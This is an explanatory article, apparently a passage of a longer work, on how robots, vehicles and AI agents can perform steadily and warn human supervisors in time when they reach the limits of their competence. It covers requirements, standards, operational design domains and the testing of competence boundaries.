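# Reliable Machine Teammates: Steady Performance Across Conditions and Warning People at the Limits of Competence

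## What a reliable machine teammate has to do

A machine teammate is a robot, vehicle, decision aid or piece of software that shares a task with people who can watch it, direct it and take the work back. The category includes language-model agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Researchers on automation, many of them in aviation and the military, have come to ask that a machine teammate perform steadily across the conditions its makers built it for, and that it warn its human partners in time when it is leaving the conditions it can handle.

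Suppose an inspection robot patrols the basement corridors of a chemical plant. Every hour it drives the same route, reads pressure gauges with a camera and sends the readings to a supervisor, who oversees several such robots from a control room. Its makers say it works indoors, under normal lighting, in clear air or light haze. These conditions are its *declared operating range*, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. One night a cable starts to smoulder and smoke fills the corridor.

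In thin smoke, the robot still reads gauges as accurately as the plant requires. As the smoke thickens, it makes more errors, and at some density its accuracy falls below the required level. That density marks the robot's *competence boundary*. Only measurement can locate this boundary, and it may not be where the makers' declared range ends. For example, glare from a wet floor may make the camera's readings too inaccurate even in clear air, well inside the declared range.

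The robot may be able to detect when its readings are becoming unreliable. Software can use signs such as falling image contrast or noise from the laser rangefinder to estimate how likely the next reading is to be right. This estimate is a *self-assessment*. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats self-assessment as a form of reasoning about reasoning, in which the machine evaluates what it knows about the world, itself and its own ability. People generally know whether they can do a job, Nisar Ahmed said in CU Boulder's *Solving AI's overconfidence problem* (2020), but "Machines aren't programmed like that." This somewhat overstates how well people judge their own ability, but a human inspector would be unlikely to walk into thick smoke and keep reporting gauge values as if nothing had happened.

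A warning's timing matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose the robot warns the supervisor ninety seconds before it reaches a stairwell it can no longer see, and the supervisor must stop it before it gets there. Those ninety seconds are the *lead time*. If the supervisor needs forty seconds to leave the other screens, understand the picture and take the controls, the *handover* from machine to person succeeds. With a lead time of twenty seconds, the handover fails, and the late warning counts as a *missed warning*, just as no warning at all would. A warning about light haze that the camera could have coped with is a *false warning*. The supervisor may not respond at all, so the robot also needs a *fallback*, an action it takes by itself to reach a safe state, such as stopping well short of the stairs.

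Steady performance includes *consistency* and *robustness*. A consistent machine gives the same reading for the same gauge in the same light, whether at two o'clock or at three. A robust machine keeps performing well when something changes or fails, such as when a lamp goes out or dust settles on the lens.

### Why neither demand is enough alone

Average accuracy can hide poor performance in rare conditions. If the robot takes 1,000 readings in a month, 980 in clear air with 5 errors and 20 in smoke with 15 errors, its accuracy is 98% overall but 25% in smoke. A supervisor who has learned to expect 98% accuracy will trust the robot's readings during the fire, when three in four are wrong.

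A confidence score does not automatically help. If the robot attached "98% sure" to every reading, its *calibration* over the month would be perfect, because its stated confidence would match its actual success rate. But it would have no *discrimination*, the ability to rank successful readings above failed ones, so the score would be useless in the corridor that night.

*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a study of autonomous systems for the US Air Force, describes a case of this misplaced reliance in aviation. A DC-10 landed at Kennedy Airport about 50 knots too fast and touched down halfway along the runway. The probable cause was a faulty automatic throttle, and the crew, who were apparently not watching the airspeed, never noticed. In the study's grid of trust against reliability, high trust in an unreliable system leads to accidents like this one, and low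 trust in a reliable system leaves a useful machine idle.

Constant warnings produce that second kind of mismatch. If the robot flags 200 of its 1,000 readings, including all 20 taken in smoke, it misses nothing, but nine in ten warnings are false. The supervisor can either recheck 180 readings needlessly or learn to dismiss the alerts, including the 20 that matter. If the robot flagged all 1,000, its warnings would convey no information. Zacharias and colleagues therefore want the machine to detect when it is communicating too much or too little, so that it keeps its partner informed without overburdening them.

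Accurate warnings also can't make up for unsteady work. If the robot misread every third gauge in clear air and flagged each error, the plant would still have to send someone down the corridor about eleven times a day.

### Where the two demands came from

The first volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) came from the office of Mica Endsley, then the service's chief scientist. Its main criticism of earlier automation is that it was brittle, meaning it worked well in situations its designers had foreseen but needed a person for everything else. Endsley's office wanted future systems to be robust, able to sense, understand and handle a wide range of conditions, and to degrade gracefully when they could not.

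The 2015 volume also lists what an airman must be able to find out while overseeing a system:

- how much confidence to place in it
- whether it is working properly
- whether it is getting good data
- whether it is inside the range of situations its programming covers
- whether its actions will meet the operational goals

When smoke enters the corridor, the supervisor needs an answer to the fourth question. To make an answer possible, the volume calls for *transparency*, meaning that people can see during use what the system is doing, how well it is working and what it can handle next. It also recommends software that checks whether the assumptions behind the system's design still hold, and joint training outside normal operating conditions, so that airmen learn to recognise when a system is near its limits. On this account, airmen still have to notice much of this themselves, and they need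 training to see that a robot is hesitating because of smoke.

By 2019, more of that job had moved to the machine. Zacharias and colleagues treat proficiency and trust as separate design goals. One barrier to trust they name is a system's lack of awareness of its own health or surroundings, which can lead it to overstate its confidence in solutions made outside its normal operating envelope. They want systems to anticipate rises and falls in their own proficiency. In the most direct passage, they propose that a system report how far it is functioning "within its competency boundaries" by stating how confident it is in any recommendation or action. They also say evaluators should include trials in which the system works from stale data or outside those boundaries.

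Zacharias and colleagues propose only that such reports "would help calibrate" human trust. They give no figure there for how accurate a report should be or how early it should come. One of the works they cite for the idea, by Hutchins and colleagues (2015), shows why such reports are difficult to produce. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), that method needed experts to assign confidence values in advance for every scenario the machine might meet. The experts would have had to anticipate smoke, for example, so a self-report built this way has the same brittleness it is supposed to reveal. The 2022 framework therefore has the machine generate its confidence from information already available when it sets up and solves the task.

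The third document is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which the Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned out of concern that the research base was too thin to guide the design of systems that people would have to work with. The committee states that AI for military command must be highly reliable and robust across the broad range of missions and conditions in which commanders might use it. It also lists brittleness among the limits of AI at the time, though it expected that list to change.

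The committee judges that a team of people and AI will not outperform either working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in a timely and appropriate way. All of these are harder for people to do when the machine gives no sign of its limits.

Two of the measures the National Academies committee proposes bring these demands closer to something an engineer could test. One is the *over-promise rate*, the share of relevant task situations in which a system falls short of what its users expect. If the plant expects correct readings in any air, the inspection robot falls short in 20 cases out of 1,000, a rate of 2%. If everyone knows that it does not read gauges in smoke, the rate drops to about 0.5%, with no change to the robot. The measure thus rightly counts an honest statement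 of limits as an improvement. But a maker who promises nothing can never over-promise, so the measure should be paired with a required level of performance.

The other measure is the time a system takes to resolve its uncertainty about a situation, divided by the time available. The committee wants this ratio well below one. Suppose the robot in the corridor first detects a problem ninety seconds from the stairwell but spends sixty seconds working out whether it faces smoke or a dirty lens. The ratio is two-thirds, which leaves only thirty seconds of lead time for a supervisor who needs forty.

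### Better automation, less ready people

Those forty seconds can vary for the same supervisor. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes what she calls an automation conundrum. As designers add autonomy to a system and it becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

The 2015 Air Force volume gives three reasons for the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people overseeing automation are slow to detect that something has gone wrong and then slow to work out what it is. Interfaces often provide little feedback about the state of the system. People are bad at monitoring, and their vigilance declines after as little as half an hour. They also take in information more passively when they watch a task than when they perform it. The National Academies committee adds that manual skills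 fade when automation does the work, and that long stretches of boredom end in sudden spikes of workload.

The conundrum means that as a robot becomes steadier, its supervisor has more need of a timely warning, and the warning may also have to come earlier. A supervisor whose robot gets stuck every week practises taking over about fifty times a year. If engineers improve the robot until it gets stuck once a year, the supervisor may face the smoke with no recent practice and with good reason to be looking at another screen. Endsley's article reviews several decades of research on many kinds of system, so it supports the direction of the effect better than any particular rate. A designer still has to measure how long real supervisors need to take over.

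An alarm is therefore only part of the remedy. A buzzer can shorten the delay in detecting a problem, but it does little to shorten the delay in diagnosing it unless the supervisor can see at once that the trouble is smoke, where the robot is, and what it will do next. For this reason, the Air Force volume recommends keeping people active in decisions and using no more automation than the job requires. Following that advice gives up some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

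### The dispute over "teammate"

Some researchers think the word "teammate" does harm. In a 2021 argument that the National Academies committee sets out at length, Ben Shneiderman doubts that designers can live up to the image of a perfect teammate and expects users to be misled. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. The underlying worry is that calling a robot a colleague makes it easier to speak as though the robot, and not its maker or supervisor, had made a mistake.

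The 2015 Air Force volume warns designers against human-like faces and gestures, and against glib conversational interfaces, because they lead people to overestimate what a system can do. Johnson and Vera, who defend teaming, repeat a related caution from the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *No AI Is an Island* (2019), that people who see a machine perform a task credit it with the competence of a person who could do the same. Their example is an early boast that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than a million miles with only 16 accidents, none of which the cars had caused. The boast left out the driving conditions and the human safety drivers, who took control relatively often.

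Johnson and Vera defend the idea of teaming on other grounds. They compare playing a piece of music solo with playing it as a duet. The notes are the same, but the duet takes extra work because each player has to follow and accommodate the other. They argue that most human work resembles the duet. A machine that takes part in such work needs ways to make its state observable, share information and request assistance, and a way to determine when to use them. They class warnings, along with progress reports and helpful remarks, as an "opportunistic" form of interdependence, a soft constraint. That seems too weak at a competence boundary, because the handover cannot begin without the warning if the supervisor has no other view of the corridor.

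The National Academies committee sides with the defenders but drops much of what the critics object to. It says a teammate must be capable of interdependent work and have some autonomy in doing it. That excludes a soldier's map or helmet but includes search dogs, though nobody expects a dog to search as a person would. The committee expressly rejects the assumption that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equal in capability, responsibility or authority. It says humans should be in charge, partly because they remain legally and morally accountable.

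With that concession, the dispute has little bearing on what the machine must do. If Shneiderman is right that the inspection robot is a tool, it should work throughout its stated range and show when it is outside that range, as a good measuring instrument shows when a value is off the scale. The supervisor can hardly stay in control without learning when control is needed. If the robot is a teammate, it should work steadily and ask for help in time, as any team expects of its members. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, uses both terms for its programme on machines that evaluate their own competence, which aims, according to DSIAC's *How's My Driving?*, to turn autonomous systems from tools into trusted partners.

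Calling the robot a "teammate" affects what people assume about it before they have any evidence. A supervisor who thinks of it as a colleague will expect it to warn them when smoke makes it less reliable. If its makers have not built and tested that ability, they should say so before the first patrol.

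## Writing requirements that can be tested

Before anyone can test whether a machine warns people at its limits, its makers and buyers must agree on what counts as a failure. They record that agreement in a requirement, which is a sentence in a contract or standard that the finished system must satisfy. Several standards already include a sentence about announcing limits, but a tester applying one of them in the inspection robot's corridor would not know how thick to make the smoke or when to start timing.

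### What existing standards ask for

NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces* (2025), a chapter of the agency's human-system standard for spaceflight, requires a decision aid (software that recommends what to do) to "notify the human operator when a problem or situation is beyond the aid's capability". A crew that knows the aid lacks data or wasn't designed for the problem can supply the data or contact mission control while there is still time.

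*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the research organisation MITRE, extends the duty to automation of every kind. It requires a system to alert the operator "if its abilities do not match the task context" and to recognise when to ask for help. For nuclear plants, *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) lists a similar principle that automation should notify personnel "in a timely way" when a change in the situation makes its performance unacceptable.

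FAA's *Automation*, a chapter from the 2003 edition of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, recommends timing early warnings by an estimate of how long the user needs to adjust to the extra work. This is the most useful starting point for defining a "timely" warning, because it bases the timing on the person who has to act. The FAA concedes that designers may not know how long the user needs, and that some failures happen without warning.

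Under the FAA chapter, a system "shall" tell users about declining performance and potential failures, which makes this mandatory. It only "should" base the warning on the time users need to respond and keep false alarms rare enough that users do not come to mistrust it. A builder could therefore meet the mandatory requirement with a system that warns too late or almost constantly.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, puts more weight on testing. Recommendations 5 to 9 of HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* would require AI in safety-critical work to:

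- explain each recommendation or action in terms its users understand
- show during use how well it can handle "the current and upcoming situations", how reliable its data are and how confident it is
- undergo tests in realistic conditions with representative users
- give noticeable and timely alerts when a person has to step in
- return to a safe state when it cannot perform properly

The recommendation on testing is the strongest of these. It would require makers to show that people can detect the system's failings and take over in time to avoid an accident, even when bored or busy with something else. Having an alarm would not be enough to pass. But the society doesn't specify how many people in the trial must succeed, so a maker could still argue over the number.

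Guidance on steady performance is vaguer. The FAA lists ways to increase trust, including robustness, which it defines as being able to perform "under a variety of circumstances". McDermott and colleagues ask for behaviour that is "consistent and effective". Neither text lists the circumstances or specifies how much variation is too much.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. McDermott and colleagues explain that their requirements are generic, may contradict one another and need tailoring to each system. Engineers are supposed to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role and write specific requirements from what they learn. NASA's chapter gives many figures on other subjects, but none for the rule on announcing limits. For example, the displays a pilot flies by may lag by no more than 50 milliseconds, and one accepted test for an alarm is that it be more than 15 decibels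 louder than the background noise.

### How often requirements mention limits

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) counts how often rules of this kind appear. The team started with 72 documents, kept 14 and extracted 361 requirements about people and robots working together. Two researchers picked out the requirements independently, agreed on 87% and settled the rest by discussion. The team sorted the results into 21 narrow categories and asked five specialists to criticise them. It then tested the categories on a second set of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, in fields from aerospace to social robots.

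Rules like NASA's belong to a category called Decision Aid Limitation, which had 3 entries in the first set and none in the second. Failure Recovery, which covers what people need when automation fails or is about to fail, went from 11 entries to 1. Mavridou and colleagues see "a genuine specification gap" in how teams should behave at failure, restart and handover.

Their own tables suggest that the gap is smaller than those two rows imply, because neighbouring categories partly cover the same need.

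| Category | First set (361) | Second set (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Aid Limitation | 3 | 0 |
| Failure Recovery | 11 | 1 |
| System Status Visibility | 35 | 40 |
| Robot Safe Mode | 18 | 8 |
| Safety State Preservation | 10 | 7 |

System Status Visibility includes a NASA rule that a system must show its projected future state, including any expected drop in performance. Robot Safe Mode includes another NASA rule, that a robot exceeding its safety threshold must protect itself or ask the operator to take control. Both rules are, in effect, limit warnings. But the five categories together hold only 56 of the 448 requirements in the second set, or one in eight, and many of the 40 in System Status Visibility may concern only position or battery charge.

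The count of three is also doubtful. The MITRE guide, one of the 14 original sources, contains at least four requirements that a system communicate its limitations or its capability in a given situation. NASA's rule brings the total to at least five, so at least two must have been put in another category or dropped during selection.

The selection probably lowered the numbers. Mavridou and colleagues left out "human-machine teaming" as a search term because they were looking for robots, not cognitive assistants. Decision aids are cognitive assistants, so the search was less likely to find the systems that a rule about decision aids would cover. They also excluded requirements for autonomous systems working alone. In the second set, they dropped 375 of 823 candidate statements because these described such systems or something other than teamwork. A requirement like "Stop if the rangefinder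 fails" could easily have been among them.

What people write about human-robot teams rarely includes an explicit requirement that the robot announce a limit. Requirements that the robot monitor its own performance are also scarce, with none in the first set and six in the second. A buyer who assembled a specification from published examples could easily end up with neither requirement. These counts don't measure how many working robots give such warnings, since makers can build in features that aren't in any published document.

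Limited evidence suggests that users want the warning. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 people with military backgrounds and experience of command and control, all employed by Sonalysts, the company that ran the survey. The respondents rated possible features of a simulated environment for research on human-AI teams, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that autonomous teammates must watch for conditions in which failure is likely and tell people not to rely on them there. Six people strongly agreed, three agreed and three were neutral, giving a mean of 4.25.

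That is clear support, but the duty to warn did not stand out. Three other features scored the same, including obedience to a chain of command, and notifying teammates of progress scored 4.67. The statement also concerned reliance on the automation in such situations "in the future", which is closer to advice for next time than to a warning during the event. McCarthy and colleagues add that their respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents. The survey supports including the duty in a specification, but it doesn't show how early or how accurate the warning should be.

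### What the law demands

Many of the texts above bind a builder only when an agency adopts them or a contract requires them, but the EU's AI Act and the UN's vehicle regulations have legal force of their own.

Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI used as a safety component in gas or electricity supply. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and robustness, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

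None of the three articles expressly requires a live warning when a system reaches the limits of its competence. A manual that listed thick smoke as a threat to accuracy would meet much of Article 13, even if the robot never raised an alarm. Article 14 comes closer to requiring a warning, since supervisors can hardly notice an anomaly that no display shows them, but it sets no lead time or error rate.

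As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these articles from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest. Builders should check the current consolidated text before relying on either pair of dates.

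UN Regulation No. 157 is far more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the driver stays available to take over. It came into force in January 2021 for the countries that apply it. When the car is approaching a limit known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must signal the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop first if the driver did nothing. When something unexpected happens, the system must signal as soon as it detects the problem. The signal must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the signal began.

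These clauses specify a trigger, a timing requirement and a fallback, all of which engineers can check on a test track. But the regulation doesn't limit the share of requests that may be missed or false, and a driver who has been watching a film may not be able to make sense of the road within the 10-second minimum. The UN has also been working on a broader regulation for all automated driving systems, so vehicle makers should check which rules now apply in each market.

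### Rewriting one requirement

For the inspection robot, NASA's rule would become "the robot shall notify the supervisor when a situation is beyond its capability". The version below adds the missing details for one capability, detecting a stairwell in time to stop. The numbers are invented, and a real plant would have to replace them with measurements.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Triggering conditions | A fixed smoke meter shows visibility below 5 metres on the route ahead, or the robot's rangefinder has sent no valid data for 1 second |
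| Lead time | At least 60 seconds before the last moment at which a stop command would halt the robot short of the stairs |
| Missed warnings | At most 1 in 100 approaches to a stairwell under the triggering conditions |
| False warnings | At most 1 in 500 patrols on which no triggering condition occurs |
| Channel | A tone and a flashing banner on every screen at the supervisor's desk until the supervisor acknowledges them |
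| Content | Where the robot is, what has gone wrong, how much time is left and what the robot will do if nobody responds |
| Fallback | If no command arrives in time, the robot stops at least 2 metres short of the stairs. If a triggering condition arises with too little time left for a full warning, it stops at once and then raises the alarm |

Sherry (2025) offers a way to work out the lead time. The time between the triggering condition and the hazard must be long enough for people to recognise the situation and react, and for the machine to respond. For example, smoke might cut visibility below 5 metres when the robot is 90 seconds from the stairs. The robot takes 10 seconds to confirm the problem and sound the alarm, the supervisor takes 40 seconds to understand it and send a stop command, and the robot takes 5 seconds to brake. The total is 55 seconds, which leaves a margin of 35 seconds.

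The lead time here is 75 seconds, because the alarm sounds 80 seconds before the machine reaches the stairs and the command must arrive at least 5 seconds before it does. The requirement is 60 seconds rather than 40 because other supervisors, or the same one at four in the morning, will be slower.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without triggering conditions, the two sides cannot agree on whether a warning was due. If the robot fell down the stairs in moderate smoke, its makers could argue that the smoke was within its capability and that it had just made a mistake. Under aviation guidance collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), designers have to establish how they will determine which conditions require an alert. The separate smoke meter is needed because, if the trigger were the robot's own estimate of visibility, a robot whose sensor never registered smoke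 would pass every test.

The requirement needs to specify a lead time, because otherwise a robot could comply by sounding a buzzer as its front wheels leave the top step. NASA exempts situations that leave too little time for a person to intervene, which is reasonable when smoke bursts from a vent beside the stairs. But if testers measured the available time from when the robot detected the smoke, slow detection could make almost any situation exempt. Testers should therefore time the warning against the smoke meter's readings, and count the sudden cases separately so that they do not hide late warnings.

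Taken literally, "shall notify" allows no missed warnings, and no finite number of trials can prove that a robot never misses one. If the parties settle for one successful demonstration instead, a robot that warns only half the time has an even chance of passing. Testers can plan for a limit of 1 missed warning in 100, although verifying it takes hundreds of smoke trials.

Without a limit on false warnings, a robot whose alarm never stops would meet all the other requirements. This limit needs its own denominator because smoke is so rare. The robot makes 8,760 hourly patrols a year. At 1 false warning per 500 patrols, the supervisor gets about 18 false alarms a year, so if there is one real fire, 18 of the 19 alarms are false. The FAA warns that even a very sensitive system produces mostly false alarms when the event is unlikely. Whether 18 a year is tolerable depends on how much harm a false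 alarm and a missed fire would each do to the plant.

If a requirement doesn't specify how people must be notified, the makers can count a line in a log file as a notification. A US aviation rule quoted by Mavridou and colleagues requires warnings to attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. People also switch alarms off. A supervisor who silenced the smoke alert during maintenance and forgot about it would hear nothing in a fire, so NASA requires systems to report which alerts are inhibited.

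A timely warning can still leave people confused if its content is poor. Sherry describes a case in which airspeed sensors froze intermittently and gave conflicting speeds. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received streams of error messages without knowing what was happening. The robot's equivalent would be a banner reading "navigation fault 47". NASA requires that operators have enough information to confirm or rule out an explanation before choosing a safe course of action. For the robot, a live camera picture beside the words "smoke, stairs in 80 seconds" might be enough.

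Without a fallback, safety depends on the supervisor being at the desk. Under NASA's standard, a system must stay safe if the operator does not take control when asked. The fallback must also not rely on the ability that has just failed. A robot that can't see the stairs has to stop by using its stored map and counting wheel turns, and testers should try this with the camera and rangefinder covered. Even if the robot can stop by itself, it still needs to call the supervisor, because a stopped robot leaves gauges unread during a fire and may block the corridor, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

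The same parts work for software, although lead time may need to be measured differently. A language-model agent that tidies a company's files can do a lot of damage in one second or none in an hour, so its lead time is better expressed as a point in the task. It should warn people before the first step that no one can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a folder. Triggering conditions could include a failed backup or conflicting instructions, and the fallback is to leave the files alone.

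Even the full version has a loophole. In negotiations, the makers could ask for a trigger of 30 metres of visibility where the plant wanted 5. The robot would then stop and call for help in the lightest haze, passing the test while doing little of its job. The warning requirement therefore needs to be paired with a minimum for steady performance, which the robot should have to meet in each condition, not just on average. For example, it might have to read at least 98% of gauges correctly in clear air, in light haze, with glare from a wet floor and with one lamp out.

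## Defining the conditions a system can handle

A requirement to read 98% of gauges correctly in light haze can be tested only if the makers and the plant agree on what counts as light haze. That definition belongs in the declared operating range. Car makers have the most practice at writing such ranges, and aviation regulators have more recently adapted the idea to machine learning.

### Writing the declared range

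In SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, a system's operational design domain can include limits on weather, place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example is a driverless vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A map and a speedometer are enough to check most of those limits. Another example limits a system to "fair weather", which two people could easily interpret differently. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, existing definitions are often too ambiguous for engineers to check whether their test data contain the declared conditions.

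ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, gives makers a checklist. It sorts attributes into scenery (such as road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures), environmental conditions (such as wind, rain, airborne particles, light and connectivity) and moving things, including the vehicle itself. It calls for objective boundaries, and an annex deals with factors inside the vehicle. A similar list for the inspection robot might look like this, with invented limits:

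| Attribute | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Place | Basement corridors on the robot's stored map |
| Air | Visibility of at least 10 metres on the fixed smoke meter |
| Light | At least 50 lux at the gauge |
| Floor | Slope of at most 3 degrees, no water deeper than 5 millimetres |
| Traffic | At most four people within 10 metres, no forklifts |
| Connectivity | No gap in the radio link longer than 5 seconds |
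| User | A supervisor trained on this robot and overseeing at most six |

Some limits need a duration as well as a value. J3016 describes a car designed to operate only where lane lines are visible. It can cross a short stretch of faded paint by following its map and the vehicle ahead, but if the lines stay hidden for longer, it asks the driver to take over. Similarly, without the 5 seconds in the connectivity row, the robot would have to stop whenever the radio signal dropped briefly.

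In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks makers to describe the operating conditions of the whole system, then derive a more detailed range for the part that contains the learned model. This range can include properties of the sensor data, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. These properties are useful because haze reaches the model only as reduced contrast in an image, and a dirty lens can produce much the same image in clean air. EASA also wants specialists to review the parameters, their limits and how they depend on one another.

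These documents are at different stages. The 2021 edition of J3016 is still current, but its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. ISO 34503 is in its first edition. EASA's guidance is a concept paper in its second issue, and its suggested ways of complying are not final. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation in 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards those specific requirements.

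A buyer also needs a description of the place where the system will work. ISO 34503 calls this the *target operational domain* and warns that, in practice, no declared range will cover everything that can happen there. The plant's basement, for example, can fill with smoke even if the makers' declared range excludes it. By comparing the description with the declared range before purchase, the buyer can see which conditions will need a fallback or a person.

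### Inside the range but beyond competence

The makers choose the declared range, but the competence boundary depends on how well the machine actually performs. ISO 34503 covers how to write the range and leaves out the basic procedures for testing its attributes. A maker could therefore follow it closely and still declare conditions that the system handles badly. Comparing the range with the boundary gives four combinations:

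| | Performance meets the requirement | Performance falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the declared range** | Clear air and normal light | Glare from a wet floor |
| **Outside the declared range** | A dry, well-lit yard | Thick smoke |

In clear air, the robot works and the supervisor can attend to other screens. In thick smoke, it should stop and call for help, and everyone is prepared for that because of the declaration. In the dry yard, the plant loses some useful work because the robot could read the gauges there but its makers haven't declared that it can. They should test the robot in the yard before they extend the range, since until then nobody knows that the yard belongs in the left-hand column.

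The wet floor is the dangerous case because the supervisor has been told that the robot can cope with it, and so has no reason to watch the robot. Software that only checks whether conditions are within the declared limits will not raise an alarm either, because a wet floor is within those limits.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed Waymo's robotaxis to operate on freeways without a driver, but in November 2026 three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. In the same week, another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The DMV said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

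The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The order covers only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluates its cars' performance, a spokesperson said in Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Before the pause, it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

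The regulator's permit covered freeways as a type of road, but the cars failed in a narrower condition, driving into freeway sections that were closed for work. Makers can include or exclude that condition when they define a system's range. In one J3016 example, a system's range excludes roads under construction. In another, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks inside its range, reports that it can't get past them and receives a new path from a remote human. If Waymo's engineers had excluded construction closures, the cars failed to detect that they were leaving their range. If the engineers had not, the range included a condition the cars could not handle reliably.

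Waymo's average safety record gave little sign of the problem. Fortune reported that month that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But a crash rate doesn't count cases where a car drives among road workers and happens to miss them, and Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

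A bill in the US Senate would make manufacturers define and publish their vehicles' operational design domains and keep the vehicles inside them, according to Congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act*. This would help most with cars that leave their domains, and less where a domain is too broad, unless regulators also demanded evidence of performance throughout it.

Gaps of this kind can occur between rooms in the same building. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, used camera images that a robot had recorded while driving through an office building. The robot's task was to find people, which it did well in the corridors, where they stood upright in plain view, and badly in a lab room, where they sat or leaned behind desks and chairs. The description "indoors, in an office building" would have covered both. The demonstration used one recorded route,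 and a person judged where the robot was competent, so it provides no error rates. But it shows that a list of conditions may omit the attribute that matters, which in this case was how much of a person the furniture hid.

### Mapping the boundary

Finding the boundary starts with a performance threshold. Suppose the plant wants to send the inspection robot into the yard and requires 98% of readings to be correct, or at most 20 errors in 1,000. The makers think that rain and darkness are the likely threats, so they collect 1,000 readings in each of four conditions. The figures are invented:

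| | Daylight | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 99.5% correct | 99.2% correct |
| **Rain** | 99.1% correct | 92.0% correct |

Rain alone adds 4 errors per 1,000 readings and darkness alone adds 3, but a rainy night produces 80 errors. If the two effects added up, it would produce 12 and the robot would pass easily. One possible cause of the extra errors is that the robot turns on its lamp in the dark and raindrops scatter the light back into the camera. Testers who varied one condition at a time would have missed this and approved the robot for both rain and darkness.

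The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the error rate from the conditions. A common choice is logistic regression, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. If *p* is the probability of an error, the model is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × rain + *c* × dark + *d* × rain × dark

Here "rain" and "dark" are each 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it isn't. The last term is the *interaction*, the extra effect of having both at once. Fitted to the first three table cells without the interaction, the model predicts an error rate of 1.4% on rainy nights, which would pass. The measured rate is 8%. To match it, *d* has to be about 1.8, which multiplies the odds of an error by six.

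Testers would measure rain in millimetres per hour and light in lux. The fitted model then gives an error rate for every combination of the two, and the competence boundary is the line along which that rate reaches 2%. After a first rough fit, further tests are most informative near this line, because even a thousand more readings on a dry afternoon would do little to locate it.

The number of readings matters too. One error in 100 readings is an observed accuracy of 99%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate extends above 5%, so the result can't show that the robot meets the requirement. Nine errors in 1,000 give an upper limit of about 1.7%, which is low enough to show that it does. These limits are valid only if the readings are independent. If all the rainy-night readings came from one night, they would mostly reflect that night's rain and the state of the lens, so testers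 should spread them over many nights.

The makers can then write the result into the declared range. ISO 34503 provides for conditional statements, and EASA notes that the limit for one parameter may depend on the value of another. The robot's range could therefore include daytime rain and dry nights but exclude rain after dark. The makers should also set the limits some distance inside the fitted line, because the line is only an estimate.

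### Choosing what to test

Two attributes with two levels each give four combinations, but ten with five levels each give about 9.8 million. Testing them all with 100 readings per combination would take more than 80,000 years at the robot's usual 1,000 readings a month. Simulation is far faster, but each additional attribute with five levels still multiplies the number of combinations to test by five.

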